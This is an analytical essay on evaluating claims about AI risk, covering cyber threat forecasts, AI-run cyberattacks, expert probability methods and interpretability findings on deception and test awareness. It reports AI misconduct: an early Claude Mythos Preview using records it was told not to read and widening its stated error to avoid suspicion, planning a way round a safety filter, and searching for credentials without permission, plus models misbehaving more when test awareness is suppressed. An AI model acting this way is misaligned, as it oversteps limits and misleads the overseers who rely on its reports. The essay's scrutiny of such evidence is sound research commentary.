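According to METR's summary, the February section concluded that there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research in some field. The version below separates the judgements. The severity and likelihood figures are invented, and the confidence grades are an interpretation of METR's review.

| Label | Rewritten conclusion |
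|---|---|
| Severity | At least a million deaths, or a comparable disaster |
| Likelihood | Below 0.1% in the year after release |
| Confidence on the February evidence | Low. Fifteen of 16 employees put the chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer |
| Confidence on the evidence by May | Moderate. METR's tests and months of public use revealed no ability to automate a key field |
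| Main assumptions | AI research would be automated before weapons research, and partial automation would not be enough to cause a catastrophe |
| What would change the judgement | The model completes a research project of several weeks unaided, or measured progress in AI research speeds up sharply |
| Action | Repeat the survey with finer answers and more people, and track the pace of research |

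The two rows on confidence matter most. A reader with only the February evidence could reasonably have rejected "below 0.1%", just as METR said it would probably have rejected "very low". By May the same reader could have accepted the figure without finding the survey any more convincing.

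## Checking a threat assessment or a forecast of catastrophe

A developer can test its own models, but a threat analyst has to judge what hostile people are doing or will do, usually from a few observations of their activity. Anyone who forecasts a catastrophe from AI has no past cases to count. Analysts and forecasters both tend to state a likelihood without saying how severe the harm would be or how confident they are in the estimate.

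### The British assessment of May 2025

In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast how AI would change cyber attacks over the next two years. Its report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, follows the British intelligence yardstick, so its probability words have published ranges. Five of the seven sentences in its key judgements contain "almost certainly", which means about 95% or more. Some of these would have been hard to get wrong, such as the claim that insufficient cyber security will almost certainly give capable attackers more opportunity to misuse AI.

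The NCSC gives no level of confidence for any judgement, although British analysts can rate their confidence as High, Moderate or Low. It warns that "Technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a 55–75% chance of some unspecified surprise. The warning is about confidence, though it is worded as a likelihood. Readers can't tell which of the other judgements a surprise would change, or how any of them can be "almost certainly" true when a surprise is likely.

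The NCSC assessment gives even less attention to severity. NCSC judges that AI will "highly likely" increase the "volume and impact" of intrusions, but the impact could be anything from an office losing a morning's email to a hospital closing its emergency department. NCSC could have used the impact scale in the British government's register of national risks.

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, the January 2024 predecessor, was more explicit in some ways. It stated a main assumption, that there would be no breakthrough in transformative AI during the period, and included a table grading how much AI would help three classes of attacker with each stage of their work, from "minimal uplift" to "significant uplift". The 2025 assessment has neither. The table graded help to attackers, not harm to victims, and one cell read "Realistic possibility of uplift", which is a likelihood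 on a scale meant for size. Still, a reader could have checked the table cell by cell two years later.

### What would count against "unlikely"

In 2025, NCSC judged that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was unlikely in the period to 2027. This judgement has attracted more evidence since then than any of the others made that year. "Unlikely" means a chance of about 25–35%. NCSC's next sentence, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", has no probability word. Taken literally, it rules out something that NCSC had just given roughly a three in ten chance. A single confirmed attack with nobody in the loop would refute that sentence but not the "unlikely" judgement.

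A single event still gives some evidence about a forecast of 30%. If the attack happens, that favours a rival who said 80% over NCSC by about 2.7 to 1 (0.8/0.3), and NCSC over a rival who said 5% by 6 to 1. A fair test of NCSC's forecasting would need many judgements. Suppose NCSC had called ten unrelated events "unlikely" and each had a 30% chance of happening. About three of them should happen. The chance of seven or more happening would be only about 1%, and the chance of none about 3%, so either result would suggest that NCSC was using the word badly.

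This judgement is harder to score because NCSC doesn't define "advanced" or say whether "to 2027" includes that year. Companies also use the word "first" loosely. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig described a ransomware attack run entirely by an AI agent, according to The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026). TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* followed in August. In November Google's analysts said they believed they had found the first attack that AI ran from start to finish, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). Sysdig's claim covers only ransomware, but the Taiwan attack and the one Google reported can't both be the first in the same sense.

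In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion "driven, end-to-end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Moyo (2026) explained in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* that the agent came from an OpenAI security test. It reached a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials. The intrusion was automated and had a real victim, but no hostile group had built the system.

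Google's case is the best counterexample so far, since the attackers were hostile and, in the analysts' view, no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. But Google also found that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. On 24 November NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but said that none of the weaknesses involved was new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). NCSC could therefore accept that these attacks were automated while denying that they were advanced.

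| Evidence | Does it count against "unlikely"? |
|---|---|
| AI does most of the work, but a person approves each main step | No |
| An AI agent takes over a simulated network | Indirectly, because it shows ability but not use |
| An agent in a company's test breaks into a real organisation | Partly, because no hostile group developed it |
| A hostile group's system attacks ordinary websites unattended | Yes for "fully automated", unclear for "advanced" |
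| A hostile group's system defeats a well-defended organisation, and investigators with full logs find no human instructions | Yes |

If Google is right, the unhedged statement that people would remain in the loop was wrong. The 30% figure is harder to fault, though it looks too low in hindsight. The Astra models have taken over a well-defended simulated network unaided. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months in AISI's February 2026 estimate, compared with every eight months in its November 2025 estimate. The 2025 figure is out of date for a forecast made today, and NCSC has since published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028.

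### What Anthropic's "high confidence" covered

Companies that run AI models can see some misuse directly, so their threat reports have better evidence than most forecasts do. For the same reason, outsiders can rarely check these reports. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool for espionage. It described the campaign in a short web post, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and a 13-page report with the same title. The two documents make several claims with quite different support.

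| Claim | Wording | Grounds stated at the time |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible | "High confidence" in the post, plain fact in the report | None |
| AI did 80–90% of the tactical work | The evidence "confirms" it | Speed, number of requests and patterns of activity |
| It was the first large-scale attack without substantial human intervention | "We believe" | None |
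| About 30 organisations were targets, and a "handful" of intrusions succeeded | Plain fact | Anthropic's own investigation |
| People misuse other companies' models in similar ways | "Likely" in the report, "probably" in the post | None, since Anthropic could see only the use of Claude |

"High confidence" applied only to the claim about who did it. A hurried reader could easily assume it also covered the claims about automation and harm, especially since Anthropic never defined the term.

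The 80–90% figure is a share of "tactical" work in the Anthropic report, but the web post presents it as a share of "the campaign". Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, is quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* as saying that the hardest part was building the system that directed Claude, and that people did this. Suppose people spent 400 hours building the system, and the attacks then took 100 hours of work, of which Claude did 85. Claude would have done 85% of the attack work but only 17% of the total. Klein also said the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", and the report describes people choosing the targets and approving the main steps, so the campaign is not a counterexample to NCSC's "unlikely".

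The post also initially gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The error doesn't affect the attribution, but Anthropic used this kind of evidence to show how much was automated.

The report gives readers very little information about harm. The attackers stole private data from major technology companies and government agencies, but the report doesn't specify how much the data mattered or exactly how many victims there were. "Highly sophisticated" describes the operation, not its consequences. CyberScoop's article then opened with the claim that the group had used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations", but 30 was the number of targets. If the "handful" of successful intrusions means five, the article's figure is six times the actual number.

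### The critics and Anthropic's reply

The main complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an intrusion. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without them defenders couldn't tell whether they too were victims, and that a recent government report on Chinese espionage had included them in detail. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called Anthropic's report "90% Flex 10% Value". Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, said it contained nothing defenders could act on and described techniques that existing tools already detect.

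Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cyber-security agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had speeded up compared with ordinary tools, how often people had to step in and how reliable the results were. Answers to those questions would bear more directly on the main claim than technical indicators would. Indicators could help confirm that the intrusions took place and who was behind them, but they wouldn't show that Claude did 80% of the work.

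Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other partners. He also gave some grounds for blaming China. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and the targets suited the aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. He said there was further evidence he couldn't disclose.

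This is a decent reply, and Anthropic could have put much of it in the original report, but the grounds aren't equally strong. The office hours fit anyone working in the same time zone, which includes Taiwan and Singapore. The overlap with known groups could be very good evidence if outsiders could examine it. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American company's model when they could use a private one, and suggested that they wanted people to notice. Her observation could also count slightly against the attribution, although she didn't draw that conclusion. An outsider in November 2025 could reasonably have accepted that somebody used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, but been less confident than Anthropic about the attribution and the percentage.

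Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) improves on its earlier reporting. It includes indicators for several cases and warns that the cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse, so nobody should use them to estimate how common such attacks are. It says that people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. It also attributes the 2025 campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group, but readers can't tell whether that wording reflects a change of style or a loss of confidence. The report defines "uplift" as the boost in ability that AI gives an attacker, "or how much more harm was caused". This combines two different things, since an attacker may work ten times faster and still steal nothing of value.

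### Google and the Five Eyes agencies in 2026

Google claimed less than Anthropic about who was responsible for the automated attack it described in November 2026. It named no group or state and said only that the attackers spoke Russian, citing Russian comments in their code. Someone could plant such comments to mislead investigators, but readers can weigh the evidence for themselves. Otto mentions signs that the attackers were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites, but gives no number of victims or estimate of the damage.

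Google judged it "highly likely" that attackers would keep using such tools, which a British analyst would read as 80–90%. This is an easy forecast because it comes true if a few groups continue doing something that already works. Google's counts are more informative. In August attackers exploited 22 flaws that the software's makers didn't yet know about, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and a monthly average of eight in 2025. The counts show that such attacks rose, but not how much of the rise was due to AI.

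Government agencies can be vaguer than companies. In June 2026 the heads of the "Five Eyes" cyber-security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. It predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and adds: "The timeline is not years, it is months." It has no probability scale, level of confidence or measure of severity. It doesn't say whose expectations it means or what would count as a transformation, so nobody could later show that the prediction had failed. The head of the NCSC signed it, so the difference from the 2025 assessment comes from the kind of document, not from a lack of expertise.

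The statement was meant to get executives to act, and most of its advice doesn't depend on a precise forecast. Installing security updates faster and rehearsing for an attack are worthwhile even if an attack is fairly unlikely. But a board deciding whether to replace an old control system this year for £50 million, or gradually over five years, would need to know how likely a serious attack is and how much it would cost.

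Readers may also fill in words that a vague statement leaves out. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), says the agencies warned that advanced models are "likely to increase cyber risk". The agencies' statement never uses the word "likely", and an increase in risk is a much weaker claim than a transformation.

Headlines can also drop or change a precise probability word. That November NCSC judged a threat from AI-powered malware "highly likely", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The headline of NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief*, was "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", which made the threat sound more certain because it had no probability word. The headline of Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, said such malware was "likely" to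 hit British infrastructure by 2028, which made the threat sound less certain because "likely" is one step lower on the yardstick.

### Belief, plausibility and the chance of catastrophe

Estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, often called "p(doom)", vary widely. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a 2024 study in which a group of sceptics put it at 0.1% and a group of people concerned about AI put it at 25%. In an earlier forecasting tournament, the median "superforecaster" (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. All these figures predate the models of 2026.

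The two numbers may not describe the same event either. Lohn first presents the 25% as an estimate of existential catastrophe and later as one of extinction. An existential catastrophe could leave people alive, for example in a permanently ruined civilisation, so it should be at least as probable as extinction. A reader has to check the event, the deadline and the date of each forecast before comparing them.

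Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that a single probability hides what experts don't know. He proposes dividing each judgement into three shares that add up to 1: evidence for the catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). From these he calculates

belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C/(C + N)

He illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four can have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. In the same way, two experts can both say 25% and mean very different things.

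| | Die | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for, or belief | 1/6 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Evidence against | 2/6 | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| Ignorance | 3/6 | 0 | 0.996 |
| Plausibility | 4/6 | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| Probability | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Two experts may both put the chance of catastrophe at one in four, although the first claims to know everything relevant and the second has almost no evidence, the little there is leaning three to one against catastrophe. A government would want to know which expert it was listening to, if only because research could change the second expert's mind completely.

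Lohn sometimes calls belief "confidence", but his ignorance share is nearer to what intelligence analysts mean by low confidence.

The triplets can also help locate where two groups disagree. The sceptics and the concerned group could in principle have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and still arrive at 0.1% and 25%, if the sceptics gave a share of 0.4995 to evidence against it and the concerned group gave only 0.0015. They would then disagree only about the case for safety. Lohn doesn't claim that this happened. The groups probably differed on the case for doom as well, since the concerned participants found it telling that more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

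### The case against replacing the single number

A single probability can already take ignorance into account. Suppose you think each hidden side of the die has a chance r of bearing a star. The probability of rolling one is then

(1 + 3r)/6

Lohn's 1/3 comes from setting r at 1/3. Someone who also allows for the hidden sides, but thinks each is as likely to have a star as not, would set r at 1/2 and get 5/12, or about 42%. The second expert's 25% depends on a similar choice, because Lohn's formula leaves out the ignorance share. Splitting that share evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give 49.9%. Under the formula, an expert with even slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against would get a probability of 100%.

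The single number doesn't show how easily the estimate might change. The half-hidden die and a fully inspected die with two stars both give a one in three chance of a star on the next roll, so you should accept the same bet on either. But if somebody shows you one more side of the half-hidden die, your estimate moves to about 44% or 28% (assuming the hidden sides are independent), while the estimate for the other die stays at 33%. Kaplan and Garrick's curve captures this difference using only probability theory. Lohn objects that analysts who draw such a curve usually have to assume a shape they can't justify. That is true, but an expert asked to choose between 0.996 and 0.95 for ignorance has much the same problem. Lohn concedes that his method, too, attempts "to quantify the unknowable", and that experts have had less practice with it. He considers clearer communication more important than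 accuracy here.

Belief and plausibility are also hard to act on. If a precaution is worthwhile above a likelihood of 2%, the second expert's range of 0.1% to 99.7% doesn't show whether to take it. The official still needs a probability, or a rule such as Wald's, which considers only the worst case.

The term "plausibility" could badly mislead the public. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and lead to more aggressive policy. If a headline reported that an expert finds an AI catastrophe "99.7% plausible", readers would think it was nearly certain, when the number is high only because the expert knows so little. Almost any unprecedented disaster could get a high score for the same reason.

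When several experts' judgements are combined, the result also depends on what their remaining belief represents. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15% certain of catastrophe and another who is 20% certain, and treats their judgements as independent evidence. If the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, the combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%, which is higher than either expert's. If the remainders are evidence against catastrophe, agreement on catastrophe has a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and agreement on safety has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03/0.71, or about 4%, for catastrophe. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

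If both experts have merely read the same articles, their judgements aren't independent, and Lohn recommends a kind of averaging called logarithmic pooling. This gives about 17% for the same estimates of 15% and 20%.

| What the analyst assumes | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The remainders are ignorance, and the experts are independent | 32% | 100% |
| The remainders are evidence against, with Dempster's rule | 4% | 4% |
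| The remainders are evidence against, with Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| The remainders are evidence against, and the experts share their sources | 17% | 17% |

The combined belief therefore varies about tenfold with the analyst's assumptions, even though the experts' statements stay the same. People who study AI risk read many of the same papers and talk to one another, so it would usually be a mistake to treat their views as independent.

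Lohn acknowledges that combining judgments can give paradoxical results. Suppose two investigators examine a power cut. One is 99% sure of a hardware fault, the other is 99% sure of human error, and each leaves 1% for an AI attack. Dempster's rule makes an attack 100% certain, because it is the only explanation to which both give any weight. Yager's rule avoids this absurd result by assigning nearly all the weight to ignorance, but its output is then almost uninformative.

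The simplest part of Lohn's proposal avoids these difficulties. He wants officials to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert can answer both questions in ordinary sentences. One who says 25% might add that the evidence for catastrophe is mostly theoretical, that the evidence against it comes from weaker systems than the ones she fears, and that a reliable way to detect hidden goals would bring her estimate below 5%. An official would learn more from that answer than from a triplet, and could compare it with another expert's without choosing a rule for combining them.

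## Checking an interpretability finding

A reliable way to detect hidden goals would change many forecasts of catastrophe, and interpretability researchers are trying to develop one. They often give their findings names such as "deception feature", but what they measured is usually much narrower than the name suggests.

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and recalculates that list at every layer of the network. Researchers record this internal activity and look for patterns that accompany a behaviour or cause it. A *feature* is a pattern of activity that researchers take to stand for a concept. A *probe* is a simple formula, fitted to labelled examples, that scores the activity for signs of something such as lying. In an *intervention*, researchers strengthen or suppress a pattern while the model runs and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

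Many features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a few patterns at a time, chosen from a dictionary that may hold millions. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate a pattern most strongly and writes a short label for it.

Probes and interventions can both start from a subtraction. To find a pattern for "being tested", researchers give the model some prompts that mention a test and some matched prompts that don't, and calculate

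v = average activity on the test prompts − average activity on the other prompts

A probe measures how far the activity on a new prompt points in the direction of v. Researchers subtract a multiple of v from the activity to suppress the pattern, a method they call steering.

### From a measurement to a safety claim

A safety claim based on internal activity needs support at five steps, and evidence for one step may say nothing about the next.

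| Step | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The activity accompanies the behaviour | It is just as common without the behaviour |
| Cause | Changing the activity changes the behaviour | Changing a random pattern has the same effect |
| Label | The name describes what the activity responds to | The pattern fires in innocent cases, or stays silent in clear ones |
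| Generality | The result holds for other prompts, tasks and models | It disappears when the prompts change format |
| Relevance | The behaviour could do serious harm | The behaviour is trivial, or happens only in a contrived setting |

Severity is part of a finding's relevance, but an alarming label can make a finding seem severe before anyone has checked that the model deceived somebody, let alone that the deception could hurt them. For example, Google's public dictionary of features for its Gemma models includes feature 14971, which an automatic labeller named "deception and betrayal". Reporting that "deception and betrayal" was active sounds like an accusation in a way that reporting the feature's number does not.

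*The Secret Agenda* (2025) checked such labels against a game in which models plainly lied. Feature 14971 did not activate during most of the lies, and neither did others labelled "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech". Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably. A bad label can therefore reassure people as well as frighten them, since a monitor that relied on the inactive features would have missed most of the lying.

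### A "deception" feature that fired on roleplay

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 with a system card that discusses a "fraud/deception" feature. The feature came from a dictionary of about three million features, which Anthropic built from the model's middle layer using a version from partway through training. It fired on descriptions of scams, often ones where somebody assumes a false identity, and it made the model more likely to produce the words "fake", "false" and "disguise", both of which fit the label.

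The researchers then saw that the feature often fired when a prompt asked the model to play a human character. The card gives three examples. One is harmless practice for call-centre staff. In another, the instructions tell the model that people must always think they are speaking with a real human, but the feature fired before that, at a request for empathetic, professional emails. In the third, it fired on descriptions of the character's human traits.

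Three chosen examples show that the feature can fire on roleplay, but not how often it does, and the card gives no rate. The discussion of this feature also reports no intervention, so readers can't tell whether the activity affected the model's behavior. The label may be wrong too. Swindlers and actors both pretend to be somebody else, so if the researchers had called the feature "assumed identity", its activity during roleplay would not have been surprising.

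Anthropic found it "somewhat concerning" that the feature fired when the roleplay wasn't meant to mislead. It suggested that the model might have been checking whether the roleplay was deceptive so that it could refuse if necessary, but could not rule out that the model "regarded the roleplay as deceptive". As a further check, the researchers had the model analyse the call-centre transcript. The model raised the possibility of "deceptive roleplay" and then found no sign that the assistant was being "deceptively compliant", which slightly favours the first, more benign explanation. Anthropic still titled the section "Internal conflation of roleplay with deception", which presents the conflation as a fact although the text leaves it open.

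The examples themselves are low-stakes, since rehearsing customer service harms nobody. Anthropic worried that training a model to play humans might reinforce whatever the model has learned about fraud. That is reasonable to investigate, but three examples of a feature firing are very weak evidence that training has this effect.

The same card contains a better-supported case. An early version of the model searched the web and received invented news reports that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model didn't mention the reports and gave the user a cheerful summary of the field. Two features were active, one labelled "holding back one's true thoughts" and one for ignoring prompt injections, which are instructions or false information planted in material a model will read. Anthropic concluded that the model had taken the reports for an attack, as it was trained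 to do, and had internally treated its silence as a form of concealment.

As a second source of evidence, the researchers had the model write 30 analyses of the transcript, and 12 mentioned that the response could count as uncooperative or deceptive. All 30 concern a single conversation, so they don't show how common such concealment is. Anthropic found the same pattern in "a number of" other training transcripts but didn't give the number. It didn't consider the two omissions it had seen particularly worrying. A fair summary would be that there is some evidence of an unwanted internal association, with little harm so far.

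### Awareness of being tested

Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model suspects it is being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge one leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. A model may also recognise a test without saying so, and in April 2026 Anthropic tried to measure how often Claude Mythos Preview did this.

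The researchers used a tool that translates internal activity into text. They applied it at the point just before each of the model's replies in automated audits, having removed the transcripts that openly mentioned an evaluation. A grader then looked for phrases such as "simulated AI safety evaluation" in the translations. Anthropic reported these results for individual replies:

| Judgement | Share of replies in audits |
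|---|---|
| No sign of awareness | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Some awareness, mostly unspoken | 7.6% |

As a control, the researchers examined 465 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for programming. Only seven of about 2,700 replies, roughly 0.3%, showed signs of awareness, so the signs were nearly 30 times as common in the audits. This is good evidence that the tool detected a difference between the two sets of conversations.

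It is weaker evidence that the difference was awareness of a test. The audits included attempts to buy enriched uranium, which programming sessions don't. Anthropic acknowledged that false signs of awareness might be more common in real high-stakes conversations, and a sample of those would have been a better control. The translator may also have added details that weren't in the activity. Anthropic built it from an earlier version of the same model and warned that it can invent details. If the activity represented only "an implausible request for uranium", a translator that had learned about AI testing might output "safety evaluation".

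The researchers also built a probe for test awareness, but found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the translations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a caution that a probe may respond to the format of test prompts instead of to the idea of a test, which helps explain why two such methods can disagree. Anthropic had more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged, and it printed four of them.

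The reported rate also depends on the unit counted. Anthropic found unspoken awareness in fewer than 7.6% of replies, but in 28.7% of separate conversations and in a majority of complete audits, some of which ended with a debriefing that discussed evaluation openly. A longer transcript is more likely to contain at least one sign of awareness. A journalist could therefore write "rarely", "in more than a quarter of conversations" or "in most audits" about the same data.

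### What happened when Anthropic suppressed the awareness

To test whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed patterns related to it and repeated its audits. An early version of Mythos Preview then spoke less of being tested and misbehaved more. Most clearly, it cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Anthropic charted the effect sizes and called the overall increase in misbehaviour "modest" in one place and "moderate" in another. Suppressing unrelated patterns, such as one that distinguishes a train arriving from a train leaving, had smaller or insignificant effects.

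That control is important because any interference with a model's activity can disturb its behaviour. Similar experiments on Opus 4.5 had given murkier results:

| Test of Opus 4.5 | Effect of suppressing awareness | Effect of suppressing random features |
|---|---|---|
| Automated audits | Modest rise in misbehaviour | Similar but weaker |
| Research sabotage; framing someone for a crime | None | Not stated |
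| Blackmail | Slight rise with some patterns | None |
| Cooperating with deception; flattery | Worse with several patterns, better with some | Sometimes as large |
| Biology questions | None of significance | Not stated |

Anthropic inferred that test awareness had a weaker effect on Opus 4.5 than on its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it warned that the experiments on the two models were not directly comparable.

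The Sonnet result had become well known in a stronger form than Anthropic's own description, "a moderate increase in misaligned behavior". In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that the model's rate of misalignment on existing tests rose from 0% to roughly 8% when Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested. They concluded that the tests "weren't measuring alignment; they were measuring evaluation awareness". The text of Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* was more careful than its headline, reporting that misbehaviour increased "in some cases".

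A rise from 0% to 8% would be a serious warning about the original tests. But a reader would need to know the rate after an equally strong random disturbance before attributing the whole rise to awareness. If the random disturbance alone had produced 3%, awareness would account for only about five of the eight points. An 8% rate in invented scenarios also doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves with real users, or how badly.

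### Labels that suggest a motive

In another episode, an early version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records that held the answer to its task. An overly broad search returned the answer anyway. The model used it, then widened its stated margin of error so the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active at the time.

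According to the kenhuangus newsletter, the internal analysis "confirmed what the behavior implied". The analysis added less than that suggests, because the model had already written down its reason, and a feature for avoiding suspicion may fire just because the text is about looking suspicious. The analysis was more useful in suggesting that the model first found the answer by accident, since no worrying features were active when it wrote the broad search.

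Sometimes features reveal something that the text doesn't. When a safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned a way for the user to add it later. Features for secrecy and evasion fired, although the plan never mentioned either. But the model's activity, when translated into text, described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting round a check and were not evidence that the model thought this was wrong. Somebody who heard only that "secrecy features" were active would assume a guilty motive.

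Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) similarly claims more in its title than in its subtitle. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. The subtitle says that the company, which sells interpretability tools, found an internal signal that "accompanies" reward hacking. That is a correlation, which is much weaker than showing that models "know." The signal could still be very useful, because a monitor needs only a correlation that holds up in new settings. A claim about what a model knew or intended also requires that the signal be labeled correctly, and usually requires evidence about causes.

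Strengthening or suppressing a feature can change a model's behaviour in ways its label would not lead you to expect. Mythos Preview once searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it had no permission to use, and a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strengthening this feature made the model more likely to stop, call the task unsafe and refuse. Suppressing it also reduced the searching, but the model then carried on with the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, a moderate boost increased misbehaviour. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the idea of a risky act and a sense that the act is bad. Strengthening patterns labelled "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common.

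### When random features look meaningful

People are good at finding a theme in a handful of texts. If they can find one in the texts that activate a meaningless pattern, a plausible label is poor evidence that a feature is real. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built dictionaries with the patterns, or the way the patterns activate, fixed at random values, and compared them with fully trained dictionaries on three standard measures.

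| Measure | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's output by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 for interpretability, but a partly random one scored 0.87. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such measures can't establish that a dictionary has learned meaningful features, and they propose comparison with partly random dictionaries as a standard check for future work.

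*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic explanations of features scored about as well on an untrained language model with random weights as on a trained one. This may be because text has structure that survives passing through a random network. If so, a feature that fires on words about fraud might reflect only the words in the prompt.

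The size of modern dictionaries makes the problem worse. If each of three million features had a one in 100,000 chance of looking like a deception feature by accident, about 30 would. Anthropic's researchers found some of their features for test awareness by listing those that best separated two sets of transcripts and picking out notable ones by hand. This is a sensible way to search, but it makes a coincidence more likely, so researchers should test features found this way on fresh transcripts.

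The critique is limited because its scores describe whole dictionaries, and a particular feature may be meaningful even if the average one is no better than chance. Anthropic's comparisons with random features directly address the critique where it concerns causal effects, but they don't test the labels. To test those, researchers could give the same labellers a mix of real features and random patterns, without telling them which were random, and count how often they gave a random pattern a label as alarming as "deception".

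Other researchers have responded to doubts about these dictionaries by changing the method or the test. Before Korznikov's paper, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on practical problems where they could measure progress. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers don't need dictionaries because a network's own neurons are understandable. He reports that in an improved version of one image model, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are "easily interpretable". As with the random baselines, this raises the question of how many neurons would seem interpretable in a network that had learned nothing.

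Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on a task with a measurable result, detecting harmful text. The neurons they selected generally did better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This kind of comparison is more informative than an interpretability score because it shows what the method adds to one that is simpler or needs fewer resources. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) made the same kind of comparison for detecting deception and found that features from a sparse autoencoder gave no clear improvement over the raw activity. The features did as well or slightly worse on most sets of examples, and helped mainly in a setting where deception overlapped with signals about safety.

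### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

Tools that turn internal activity into text don't use fixed labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version. One copy of a language model turns a piece of activity into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

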